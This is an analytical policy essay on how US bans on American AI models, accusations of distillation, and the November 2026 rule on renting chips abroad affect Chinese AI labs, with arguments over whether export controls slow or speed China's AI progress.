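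The labs with the most money also don't always make the best models. Of the six Chinese models that set records on Epoch AI's index between January and mid-August 2026, Moonshot made three and the much larger Alibaba made two. Alibaba released the first of its two at the end of a year in which its capital spending fell every quarter, and it probably trained both mostly on chips it had bought earlier.

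## Bans on American AI models and the dispute over distillation

When Chinese users lose access to an American model, Chinese labs may gain customers but lose a source of training data. OpenAI blocked Chinese users in 2024, Anthropic extended its own ban in 2025, and in June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models for all foreigners. Each time, Chinese companies offered an alternative within about a day, which was possible only because they had already built it.

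### OpenAI's block in 2024

In late June 2024 OpenAI told Chinese developers that from 9 July it would block their access to its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use its models. OpenAI had never offered ChatGPT in China, but many Chinese apps ran on its models through the API. In *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, Lu expected the block to affect mainly those apps and the Chinese labs that trained on OpenAI's outputs. Larger companies could still buy access through Microsoft, which kept selling OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese customers on its Azure cloud service.

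Chinese labs competed for the developers OpenAI was cutting off. *Chinese AI firms try to win over OpenAI users with special offers* (Dong, 2024) reported that Zhipu (now Z.ai) offered 150 million free tokens and Alibaba 22 million, while Baidu promised new customers as many extra tokens as they had been using at OpenAI. Tencent gave new users 100 million, according to the Daily Mirror's *Chinese developers scramble as OpenAI blocks access in China*. But the labs were already in a price war when OpenAI made its announcement, so cheap tokens would soon have been available to many developers anyway.

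Some Chinese executives welcomed the block. Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the security company 360, which has its own chatbot, wrote that it would only speed up the growth of Chinese models. Dou (2024), in *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap*, reported that 360's shares rose 6.9% that day and that shares of iFlytek, another AI developer, rose 7.8%. Developers and users interviewed by the state-owned Global Times for *OpenAI's cut of China's access to its API service* (2024) said they expected little effect, though some thought the block would make Chinese labs try harder. iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, admitted there was a gap. His company presented its newest model as a match for GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

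Lu found that developers on social media doubted whether Chinese models could replace OpenAI's right away. These developers had put up with extra costs and unreliable connections to keep using OpenAI, which suggests they thought its models were clearly better.

Lu also compares the block with Google's exit from China in 2010. Baidu's share of the search market rose from under 60% in early 2009 to over 70% in mid-2010. But that period began more than a year before Google left. Google had also run a popular public service in China, whereas ChatGPT had never officially been sold there.

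Beijing had also kept American chatbots out. Chinese regulators reportedly told Tencent and Ant Group in February 2023 not to offer ChatGPT to the public. Companies must pass a security assessment and register their models before launching a public AI service in China. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the number of registered models at more than 700 by the end of 2025. Most of the Chinese consumer market would therefore have gone to Chinese models even if OpenAI had left its API open.

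### Anthropic's ownership rule in 2025

Anthropic's terms already excluded customers in China. On 4 September 2025, in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, Anthropic extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by Chinese companies. The Decoder named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies the change could affect. Anthropic said Beijing could force such companies to share data or help its intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation.

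Zhipu responded the next day with a plan for moving Claude users to its GLM-4.5 model. Customers could switch by changing one web address in their software, according to Telecom Live's *China’s AI startup Zhipu offers plan for Claude AI users to migrate* (2025). On 30 September Zhipu released GLM-4.6, which it said had advantages over Claude Sonnet 4 (Chow, *China’s Z.ai rolls out GLM-4.6*).

ByteDance took longer to adjust, and its coding tool Trae kept offering Claude until early November. A notice to users of the international version recommended GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 instead, according to GMT8 Press' *Byte and Tencent's AI programming tools have both removed the Claude model* (2025). The first two are American, so some of the business Anthropic lost because of its rule went to OpenAI and Google.

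Chinese programmers kept using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, after the rule took effect. A Chinese commentary translated in ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* describes companies that tolerated this or even reimbursed the cost. In mid-2026, however, a Chinese government database of software flaws warned that several versions of Claude Code had a "back door" that could send users' locations and identifiers to remote servers. Anthropic acknowledged the tracking code and called it an experiment to prevent distillation. Alibaba banned its staff from using the tool.

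Analysts cited in The Next Web's *Beijing flagged Claude Code as a back door* expect the dispute to speed up a move to Chinese coding tools, such as ByteDance's Trae, Alibaba's Qoder, Tencent's CodeBuddy and Zhipu's ZCode. The move had begun before Beijing's warning, and ByteDance says Trae had 1.6 million monthly users by the end of 2025. The move is incomplete, since ZCode still lets programmers switch to OpenAI's and Google's models.

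### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was for general use. Only selected cybersecurity partners could use Mythos. Three days later, the US licensing directive led Anthropic to disable both for everyone.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that the government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable was not unusually dangerous. If this finding is right, the directive did not stop Chinese users from identifying these flaws, because they could use a Chinese model to do it.

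The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day. The legal precedent may matter for longer. The law firm Mayer Brown writes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely does not count as an export. If the department's new position stands, Washington could bar foreigners from using any American lab's model by sending a letter.

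Chinese labs lost very little, because Anthropic had already barred them and had built new obstacles into Fable. Fable's filters screened for distillation attempts, among other things, and passed suspicious requests to a weaker model. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* (Shen, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who said before the directive existed that the filters might make it "nearly impossible" for Chinese developers to use Anthropic's latest model to speed up their own work.

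Chinese companies nevertheless took advantage of the directive. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and declared that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% the following Monday. The new model would probably have lifted them even without the directive.

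A few days later, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) described Chinese labs as accelerating their push into models with more than a trillion parameters just as Washington blocked foreign access. The push coincided with the block but had begun much earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a trillion parameters in July 2025, and Alibaba passed that mark in September 2025 and DeepSeek in April 2026.

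The lead-time test rules out the directive as the reason that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, and it also casts doubt on any link between Anthropic's 2025 rule and GLM-4.6:

| Model | Release | Closure shortly before | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 30 September 2025 | Anthropic's ownership rule | 26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June 2026 | US directive | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | US directive | 34 |

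DeepSeek-V3's main training run alone took 55 days, and Kimi K3 has more than four times as many parameters. Moonshot must have settled K3's design, and almost certainly started training it, before 12 June, so the directive could at most have changed the launch date or the advertising. The argument is slightly weaker for GLM-4.6, because Zhipu could have made some late improvements to an existing model in 26 days.

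Distillation from Fable 5 can't have contributed much to Kimi K3 either. Anthropic's customers could use Fable 5 for three days in June, and then again for about two weeks before Kimi K3 came out. If Moonshot did learn from American models, it probably learned mostly from older ones.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November, does pass the test, but the US government had lifted the directive four months earlier. It is hard to see why an 18-day restriction on models Moonshot was never allowed to use would have changed the company's plans.

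### How a lab learns from another lab's model

A lab that wants to distil a stronger model, the "teacher", first sends it a large number of questions. It throws out the bad answers and trains its own model, the "student", to reproduce the rest. The student goes through each answer one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

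loss = −Σ log p(token)

where p(token) is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote, and the sum runs over the whole answer. With natural logarithms, a token that the student considered 50% likely adds 0.69 to the loss, while one it considered 90% likely adds only 0.11. The student gradually learns to write as the teacher would, including the steps by which the teacher solves a problem. Alternatively, the lab can let the student write its own answers and have the teacher grade them.

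An experiment in DeepSeek's R1 paper shows how well distillation works. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways and tested each version on a 2024 mathematics contest. One version learned by trial and error for more than 10,000 training steps and scored 47.0%. The other was trained on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared, mostly with R1, and scored 72.6%. R1 itself, which is about 20 times as large, scored 79.8%.

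The student model nearly matched its teacher and did far better than the version trained by trial and error. DeepSeek was allowed to distill the teacher because it owned it. The advantage may be smaller for a large student, because large models learn better by trial and error. But the result explains why a lab short of chips would want a stronger model's answers, since someone else has already paid for the computation that produced that model.

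Distillation is also much cheaper than hiring people to write training examples. A million worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each would cost $250,000 at Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, compared with $50 million if human experts charged $50 per solution. DeepSeek's V4 Pro could write them for about $17,400, but the student model would learn from a weaker teacher.

Labs also use American models as tools. An engineer at Alibaba who writes and debugs code with Claude can build the next Qwen model faster, even if Qwen never trains on Claude's output. An effective ban would also take away this help.

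### The accusations and China's response

American companies have complained about Chinese distillation for years. Just Security dates the first known signs to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's API. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling their models on a large scale. The White House made the same accusation in April, which the Chinese embassy called "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

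On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, a smaller lab in Shanghai. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Anthropic has counted nearly 200 million exchanges with its models that it suspects were part of such campaigns.

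All of these accusers have a stake in the dispute, since Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the Chinese labs and the US government has to defend its restrictions. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) provides better evidence. It draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements, and corporate and government documents, which show Chinese organisations using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. The accusations are therefore unlikely to be entirely made up, though the documents can't confirm Anthropic's number.

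Chinese officials have also defended distillation, reportedly telling American officials in talks in July that it is a standard technique. That is true, and distillation is not in itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic object because their terms restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, points out that American developers have built products on Chinese open models too. But the Chinese labs had published those models for others to use, whereas Anthropic had told Chinese companies not to use its models.

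### Main reason or one factor among several

An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, an American policy group, and is unsympathetic to Chinese labs, called it "part of the reason" for their rapid progress.

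If each of the 200 million exchanges Anthropic counted produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 200 billion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, so even if one lab had collected all of the suspect answers, they would have made up only about 0.6% of the training data for a model of that size. The share would be larger if the answers were longer or if the lab also used answers from other American companies' models, but most of a Chinese model's training text must come from elsewhere.

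The count is much larger relative to the data used in the later stages of training, in which a model learns to reason, write code and work as an agent. Two hundred million exchanges is 250 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen. Even if several labs shared the exchanges and Anthropic mistook many ordinary ones for distillation, they could still have had a large effect. Recent progress in AI has come largely from these later stages, so the agencies' word "core" may be fair for that part of the work.

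But distillation can't explain everything Chinese labs have done. A model's answers don't reveal how to build an efficient one, so DeepSeek couldn't have copied its compressed attention memory or its 8-bit training from Claude or ChatGPT. A model trained on another model's answers also doesn't normally surpass it, yet Arena ranked Kimi K3 above Fable 5 for front-end coding, so Moonshot must have added something of its own, at least in that area.

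After Anthropic's 2025 rule, Chinese labs' lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index held steady or shrank slightly in the first half of 2026. This does not settle whether the labs depended on Claude's answers. If they did and the rule had cut them off, their lag should have grown. But the accusations suggest that the rule did not stop distillation, in which case the result shows only that the rule was weak. The labs could also still have trained on answers from OpenAI's and Google's models.

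On this evidence, distillation probably helped Chinese labs a good deal with reasoning and coding, and much less with other abilities. It would be clearer how much distillation has narrowed the gap if American labs stopped it for a year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, predicts that companies relying on distillation will struggle to keep up as detection improves, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Chinese labs have blamed some recent delays on measures against distillation, which would support his prediction if they are being honest.

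### Customers gained and training data lost

The bans have probably brought Chinese labs fewer customers than the free-token offers suggest. Beijing already kept American chatbots away from the Chinese public, and some of the business customers who lost one American model moved to another. Nearly a dozen Chinese companies competed for the rest in 2024, mostly by giving their product away, which leaves little money for research.

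Coding tools may be the exception. Programmers pay for good ones, and many in China preferred Claude until recently. A company that runs a coding tool can also record which suggestions programmers accept or delete, and train its next model on those records. Customers who move from Claude Code to Alibaba's Qoder may therefore replace some of the training data that Alibaba loses if it can no longer learn from Claude.

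Losing data could be the larger effect, because high-quality examples are scarce, as Liang reportedly told DeepSeek's investors. But a lab that loses access to the newest American model can still learn from older answers it has saved, or from the best Chinese open-weight model. It loses only the newest model's advantage over those sources. That advantage was large in 2023, when no Chinese model came close to GPT-4, and has shrunk as Chinese models have improved.

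Most of the loss also depends on enforcement. An ordinary Chinese company that wants a reliable chatbot for its customers will obey a ban because it can't risk suddenly losing service. A lab that wants training data needs access only until it has collected enough answers, so it has more reason to keep trying. A poorly enforced ban therefore drives away paying customers first and sends them to Chinese labs, while those labs keep learning from American models. Filters like the ones in Fable 5 target distillation, so they can reduce what labs learn without sending every Chinese customer to a competitor.

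## The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

Chinese labs have long used Nvidia chips they couldn't import by renting them abroad. In November 2026 the US government began to require a licence for large rentals of this kind, just as American labs were getting better at blocking distillation. Within days, news outlets reported delayed models, a cancelled data-centre deal and expectations of slower growth. The rule almost certainly caused the cancellation, but the best-known delay, to Z.ai's GLM-5.5, began before the rule took effect.

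### Why Chinese labs rented abroad

By ChinaTalk's count, rented chips supplied 36% of the compute available to Chinese companies, more than any other source. They were often better, too. Washington has never let Nvidia sell the B200 and its other top Blackwell data-centre chips to China, so renting them abroad was the main way for Chinese companies to use them without smuggling.

Moonshot rents the compute it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to a Reuters report described in Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026). KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites the news site The Information for the claim that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Moonshot's Kimi K3.

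If China lost all its rented chips, it would keep 64% of its compute. If the remaining compute then grew 2.5-fold a year, the time needed to recover the loss would be

ln(1 / 0.64) / ln(2.5) ≈ 0.49 years

or about six months. That may be too long for the country as a whole, because some renting can continue under the rule. It is probably too short for Moonshot, which has more to lose than the average company. Growth could also be slower than 2.5-fold without new chips abroad.

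### What the rule requires

News reports often describe a licence that Chinese companies need, but the duty to get one falls on the companies that supply the chips or run the data centres. The text from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers three situations:

- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to Chinese-headquartered companies.
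- A data centre that starts providing that much compute to such companies later needs a licence at that point, even if it originally bought the chips for other customers.
- A data centre that was already doing so has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or it may face restrictions on future supplies.

BIS will decide on applications case by case. The threshold is about 760 H100s, or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold also applies to linked data centres, which share work and data as if they were one. So an operator can't avoid the rule just by spreading one cluster over several buildings.

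DeepSeek-V3's main training run used 2.66 million chip-hours, so 760 H100s could repeat it in about 146 days. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used roughly three times as much compute, so repeating its training on those chips would take about 14 months. A lab can still rent enough chips in one place to run experiments, train small models or answer users' questions, but not to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Foreign companies that run Chinese open-weight models for their own customers can probably continue to do so, which gives Chinese labs another reason to publish their weights.

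The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks which videos to show on social media or which products to show in online shops. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all run businesses that could use this exemption, while Moonshot and Z.ai do little besides build AI models. The exemption may be hard to police, since a company can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model.

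A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or is owned by one. BIS considers these countries likely places for chips to be diverted to China. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls.

One large gap remains. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research company SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

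### How suppliers reacted

Suppliers began to pull back before the rule existed. Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia was making its cloud partners meet a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. Three days later, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve chips abroad while they still could. According to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), that report relied on three unnamed people, who said that one big cloud provider had discussed locking in capacity and that smaller labs were considering Southeast Asia.

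After the rule came out, some suppliers went further than it required. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips told smaller cloud companies they would supply nothing if any capacity went to Chinese firms. The rule itself allows hundreds of chips per data centre. Nanos and colleagues collect reports from Southeast Asia that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four countries there, that Dell and Supermicro told customers they couldn't deliver existing orders, and that banks paused loans for data centres. Some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

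Exporters were similarly cautious after the 2007 rule on goods with military uses. They now have an extra reason for caution, because BIS also makes claims about whether earlier rentals were legal. Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. For now, the restriction is therefore tighter in practice than on paper. That could change once BIS starts granting licences and suppliers learn what it will accept.

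AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research company SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Delayed contracts may still go ahead, so the permanent loss could be much smaller.

### The reported effects on Chinese companies

Most of the reports about Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek come from unnamed insiders. Tencent and Alibaba made their own statements, which EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) relays from a Bloomberg broadcast.

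| Company | Reported effect | Who said so | Is the rule a likely cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Cancelled a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia | Unnamed insiders | Yes |
| Moonshot | Time between major models could double to 12 months or more | Unnamed insiders | Yes, if it loses all overseas compute |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release | Unnamed insiders | Not for the missed date, but perhaps for a further delay |
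| Tencent | Next-generation model delayed, development slower | The company | Unclear |
| Alibaba | Slower cloud growth over the coming year, with the old pace returning in 2028; Chinese chips for its next model | The company | Probably in part |
| DeepSeek | Lag could grow from 3 to 6 months to 9 | Internal estimate by its researchers | No, the estimate concerns distillation |

Moonshot's cancelled deal has the clearest link to the rule. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that the company dropped it the week Washington announced the rule. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, $150 million would have bought 50 million hours on Blackwell chips, or about 5,700 chips for a year. That is far above the threshold and about 43 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3's main training run. It would have added only about 1.3% to the compute that Chinese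 companies rent abroad, so a deal can be very important to one lab without mattering much to the country.

Moonshot's forecast is less certain because it depends on the company losing all its access to chips overseas. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects its usual six-month interval between models to stretch to a year or more if that happens. This would increase the average lag even if new models were no further behind at release, because the average lag is the lag at release plus half the interval. That half would rise from three months to at least six. Moonshot could limit the increase by releasing smaller updates, as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro three months after Kimi K3.

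Z.ai wanted to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion. One of Reuters' sources said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

DeepSeek's researchers made their estimate in October, before the rule, and assumed the company would lose all access to distillation. If the lag rose from six months to nine over a year, DeepSeek would cover nine months of American progress in twelve, or three-quarters of the American pace. If it rose from three months to nine, DeepSeek would advance at half the American pace. The starting figure is optimistic, since CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Adding the same three to six months to CAISI's figure gives a lag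 of 11 to 14 months. The researchers made the estimate for internal use, so they had less reason than a spokesperson to shape it for investors or governments.

### How much the rule explains

The dates don't support blaming the rule for Z.ai's missed November release, though EconoTimes attributes the company's delay to the latest chip restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November. A model with 3 trillion parameters takes months to train, so a lab that expected to release one in November should have been nearly done by then, but Z.ai had still not finished training GLM-5.5 a week later. The News International reports that measures against distillation had already delayed the model. Nvidia's limits on rentals may also have contributed, but they became public only ten days before the rule.

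If GLM-5.5 slips further, into 2027, the delay would be easier to attribute to the rule. But Z.ai may not lose its chips at once, because a data centre that served it before the rule has until 17 February to get a licence. If the model is still unfinished in March, either an operator cut Z.ai off before that deadline, an operator failed to get a licence, or the delay has another cause.

American labs tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time, which could cause the same delays. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays a Reuters report that Moonshot switched to those companies' models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. DeepSeek's forecast was conditional on Chinese labs losing all access to distillation, which hasn't happened. But a lab that has to change teacher models mid-project may well lose weeks.

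Beijing also contributes heavily to the shortage. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong have about 58% as much computing power as all the chips Chinese companies rent abroad, although they are a poorer substitute for Blackwells than that figure suggests.

Companies have reasons to blame Washington for their delays. Z.ai has been publicly traded since January, and investors will forgive a missed release more easily if a foreign government caused it than if the training went badly. A lab that wants Beijing to allow more imports also benefits from stressing its chip shortage. But admitting to a severe shortage can scare off customers. Tencent's accounts supported its complaint about chips in 2025, though there are no comparable figures yet for the latest delays.

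Smuggled chips make the size of the loss uncertain. Nanos and colleagues conclude from their data that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be about 1.1 million chips if each needed 1.4 kilowatts, roughly what an H100 uses including its share of server and cooling power. ChinaTalk's central estimate is less than half that number, although its range extends above a million. Researchers also disagree about whether smuggling is increasing. Nanos and colleagues find that the servers moving from Southeast Asia to China became much more expensive in 2026, a sign that more of them contain AI chips. A researcher on the Bloomberg broadcast thought that smuggling had peaked by mid-2025, unless smugglers had become better at hiding it.

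### The forecast that the rule will speed up Chinese chipmaking

Some observers expect the loss of rented chips to help China's chip industry. In an AFP report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), experts said the restrictions reduce access to chips in the short term and give Beijing more incentive to develop its own. Alibaba's plan to train its next model on Chinese chips fits this forecast, but Alibaba also designs AI chips, so it has a commercial interest in showing that Chinese ones are good enough.

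SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move training to China and keep inference in data centres abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That makes sense under the rule, because inference can be spread across many small clusters, while training needs a large one. But it would mean training on Chinese chips, which are worse at training than at inference. Beijing had wanted labs to use imported H200s for training and Chinese processors for inference. Being forced to train on Chinese chips could improve their software, but the first labs to do so will lose time and have runs fail.

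Epoch AI thinks memory limits Huawei's output more than orders do, so more demand won't produce many more chips soon. The rule also has a provision aimed at Chinese chip designers, which will make it harder for them to have AI chips made abroad. Foreign factories have to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and BIS has now removed some of the ways to show this for designers from countries such as China. According to a Bloomberg report mentioned by Deccan Chronicle, Washington is considering further limits on chipmaking equipment and AI memory, which would slow production in China as well.

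Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, expects the gap between Chinese and American labs to widen over the next two years as the American labs install more powerful Nvidia chips. Sun told Bloomberg that Chinese chips can handle some inference but that training frontier models requires the most advanced processors. Sun thinks Z.ai and Moonshot will suffer most, while DeepSeek could be better placed because of its efficient designs and its experience with Huawei's chips.

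### What to watch in 2027

The size and scores of Moonshot's Kimi K4 will be better evidence of the rule's effect than its release date, which could mislead on its own. KIberblick says the model might not appear until mid-2027 if Moonshot loses its overseas compute. That would be about a year after Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026, a year after Kimi K2. The six-month interval between major releases makes sense only if Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, counts as one.

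These observations would be more useful:

| What to observe | Counts for slowing | Counts for speeding |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 | Release after March, or far fewer than 3 trillion parameters | Nothing, since an earlier release would only count against slowing |
| Best Chinese model's lag at release on the Epoch Capabilities Index, late 2027 | More than seven months | Less than three months |
| Compute used to train DeepSeek's largest model | Growth well below 2.2-fold a year | Growth well above it, mostly on Chinese chips |
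| Alibaba's next flagship, trained on Chinese chips | A long delay, or scores well below those of Nvidia-trained rivals | A lag at release shorter than the 159 days of Qwen3.7-Max |
| Huawei's output once its foreign memory runs out | Stays near 1% of Nvidia's | Rises well above Epoch AI's forecast |

The three- and seven-month limits are roughly the ends of the error range for Kimi K3's lag, so a smaller change could be noise. For Alibaba's model, it will also matter whether the company used Chinese chips for the whole training run or only the last stages, and how well the model does on questions Alibaba hasn't seen.

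Chinese labs' weaknesses could help separate the effects of the two American restrictions. A lab short of chips would likely train smaller models, use less data or limit its customers. A lab that has lost access to good teacher models could still train a very large model, but it would probably do worse at reasoning, coding and agent tasks.

Comparing Chinese labs would help too. Moonshot relies heavily on rented chips and DeepSeek seems to rely on them less, while measures against distillation affect both. Suppose that by late 2027 Moonshot's lag has grown from four months to nine and DeepSeek's from eight to ten. The difference-in-differences estimate of the rule's effect on Moonshot would be (9 − 4) − (10 − 8) = 3 months. Two labs are a very small sample, and the estimate would be too low if the rule also hurt DeepSeek, but it would still be better evidence than the change in Moonshot's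 lag alone.

None of this will test the rule unless Washington keeps it strict. BIS is taking comments until 19 January and could approve many licences. Xi Jinping is due to visit the United States in December, and either government could change its chip policy as part of a deal. If BIS licenses most of the large data centres that serve Chinese labs, a steady lag in 2027 would be weak evidence of how those labs would do without those data centres.

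## The case for slowing and the case for speeding, compared

Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips even after Washington allowed the sales, and both sides of the debate count this in their favour. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, reads it as a sign that Beijing would never have let China depend on American chips. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, attributes it to the bans, arguing that they convinced China it couldn't rely on American suppliers. The event fits both explanations, so the disagreement rests on each side's assumptions.

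### The argument that restrictions slow Chinese AI

This argument has three premises:

1. Progress in AI depends heavily on compute.
2. Chinese chips are worse and dearer than the American ones they replace, and China can't make enough of them.
3. Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway, so the restrictions add little to China's efforts.

If all three are true, restrictions take compute away from Chinese labs without giving them much in return, and the labs progress more slowly than they otherwise would.

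Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies most on the first premise. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that over a decade of evidence supports scaling laws, which predict how much models improve with more compute. He called the controls on chips and chipmaking tools "a major contributor" to the American lead and asked for tighter ones. In January 2026, he had compared chip sales to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026).

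Amodei's company, Anthropic, would gain from weaker Chinese competitors. A Tsinghua University researcher quoted in Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Karpf adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to go public. But Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic, so Amodei is also arguing against sales by one of its backers.

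Asia Society concentrates on the second premise. A finished Nvidia product contains memory and packaging that Chinese companies can't yet make at scale, so each sale gives a Chinese lab something it couldn't get at home. According to the article, imports would also free some of Huawei's chips for export to other countries. Paul Triolo, also of Asia Society, disagrees and has argued for lifting the controls on memory chips and returning roughly to the pre-2022 rules.

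FDD supports the third premise by citing the Chinese chip fund and industrial plans that predate the controls. Sullivan (2026) makes the same point in *The Tech High Ground*. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser when the chip controls began, so he is defending his own policy.

The third premise is right about what Beijing wanted, but it leaves out the Chinese chipmakers that had to buy the tools. Chinese toolmakers won few customers at home during years of state support, and their market share rose quickly only after the controls tightened. Beijing's goals had changed little, but Chinese chipmakers now had their own reason to buy domestic tools.

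### The argument that restrictions speed it up

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. If Washington can cut off supplies at any time, Chinese companies have a reason to buy Chinese products, even worse ones.
2. Guaranteed customers give Chinese chipmakers money and practice, and a common threat brings companies and the state together.
3. Labs that can't get more chips learn to make better use of the ones they have.

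On this view, China ends up with a stronger AI industry, and sooner, than if it could have kept buying American products.

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called export control "a failure" that had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support to accelerate their development", according to AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025). As evidence, he said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years. Fortune (2025) reported that by October he put the share at zero.

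Huang had a large financial interest in the matter. A month before his May remarks, Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion write-down because of the new licence requirement (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). Huang's figures are also better evidence of Nvidia's loss than of China's gain, because the Chinese share of the market rises whenever imports fall. By October 2025, Beijing was also keeping Nvidia's chips out.

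In December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the world's AI should run on American technology and that American buyers should get the best chips first (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He didn't repeat his claim that the controls had failed. He may still believe it and have left it out because senators from both parties were questioning him about smuggled chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of boosting Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang says the company complied with the rules.

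Daniel Castro heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include corporations. He argues mainly that even a threatened ban drives customers to Huawei, because no company can build a billion-dollar business on a technology that the next administration might take away. He concedes that the controls have delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to accept weaker technology, but thinks they will produce a stronger competitor in the long run. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* goes further and warns that China's subsidised research could leapfrog today's best technology. Huawei's own plans, however, would still leave its chips about four years behind Nvidia's in 2028.

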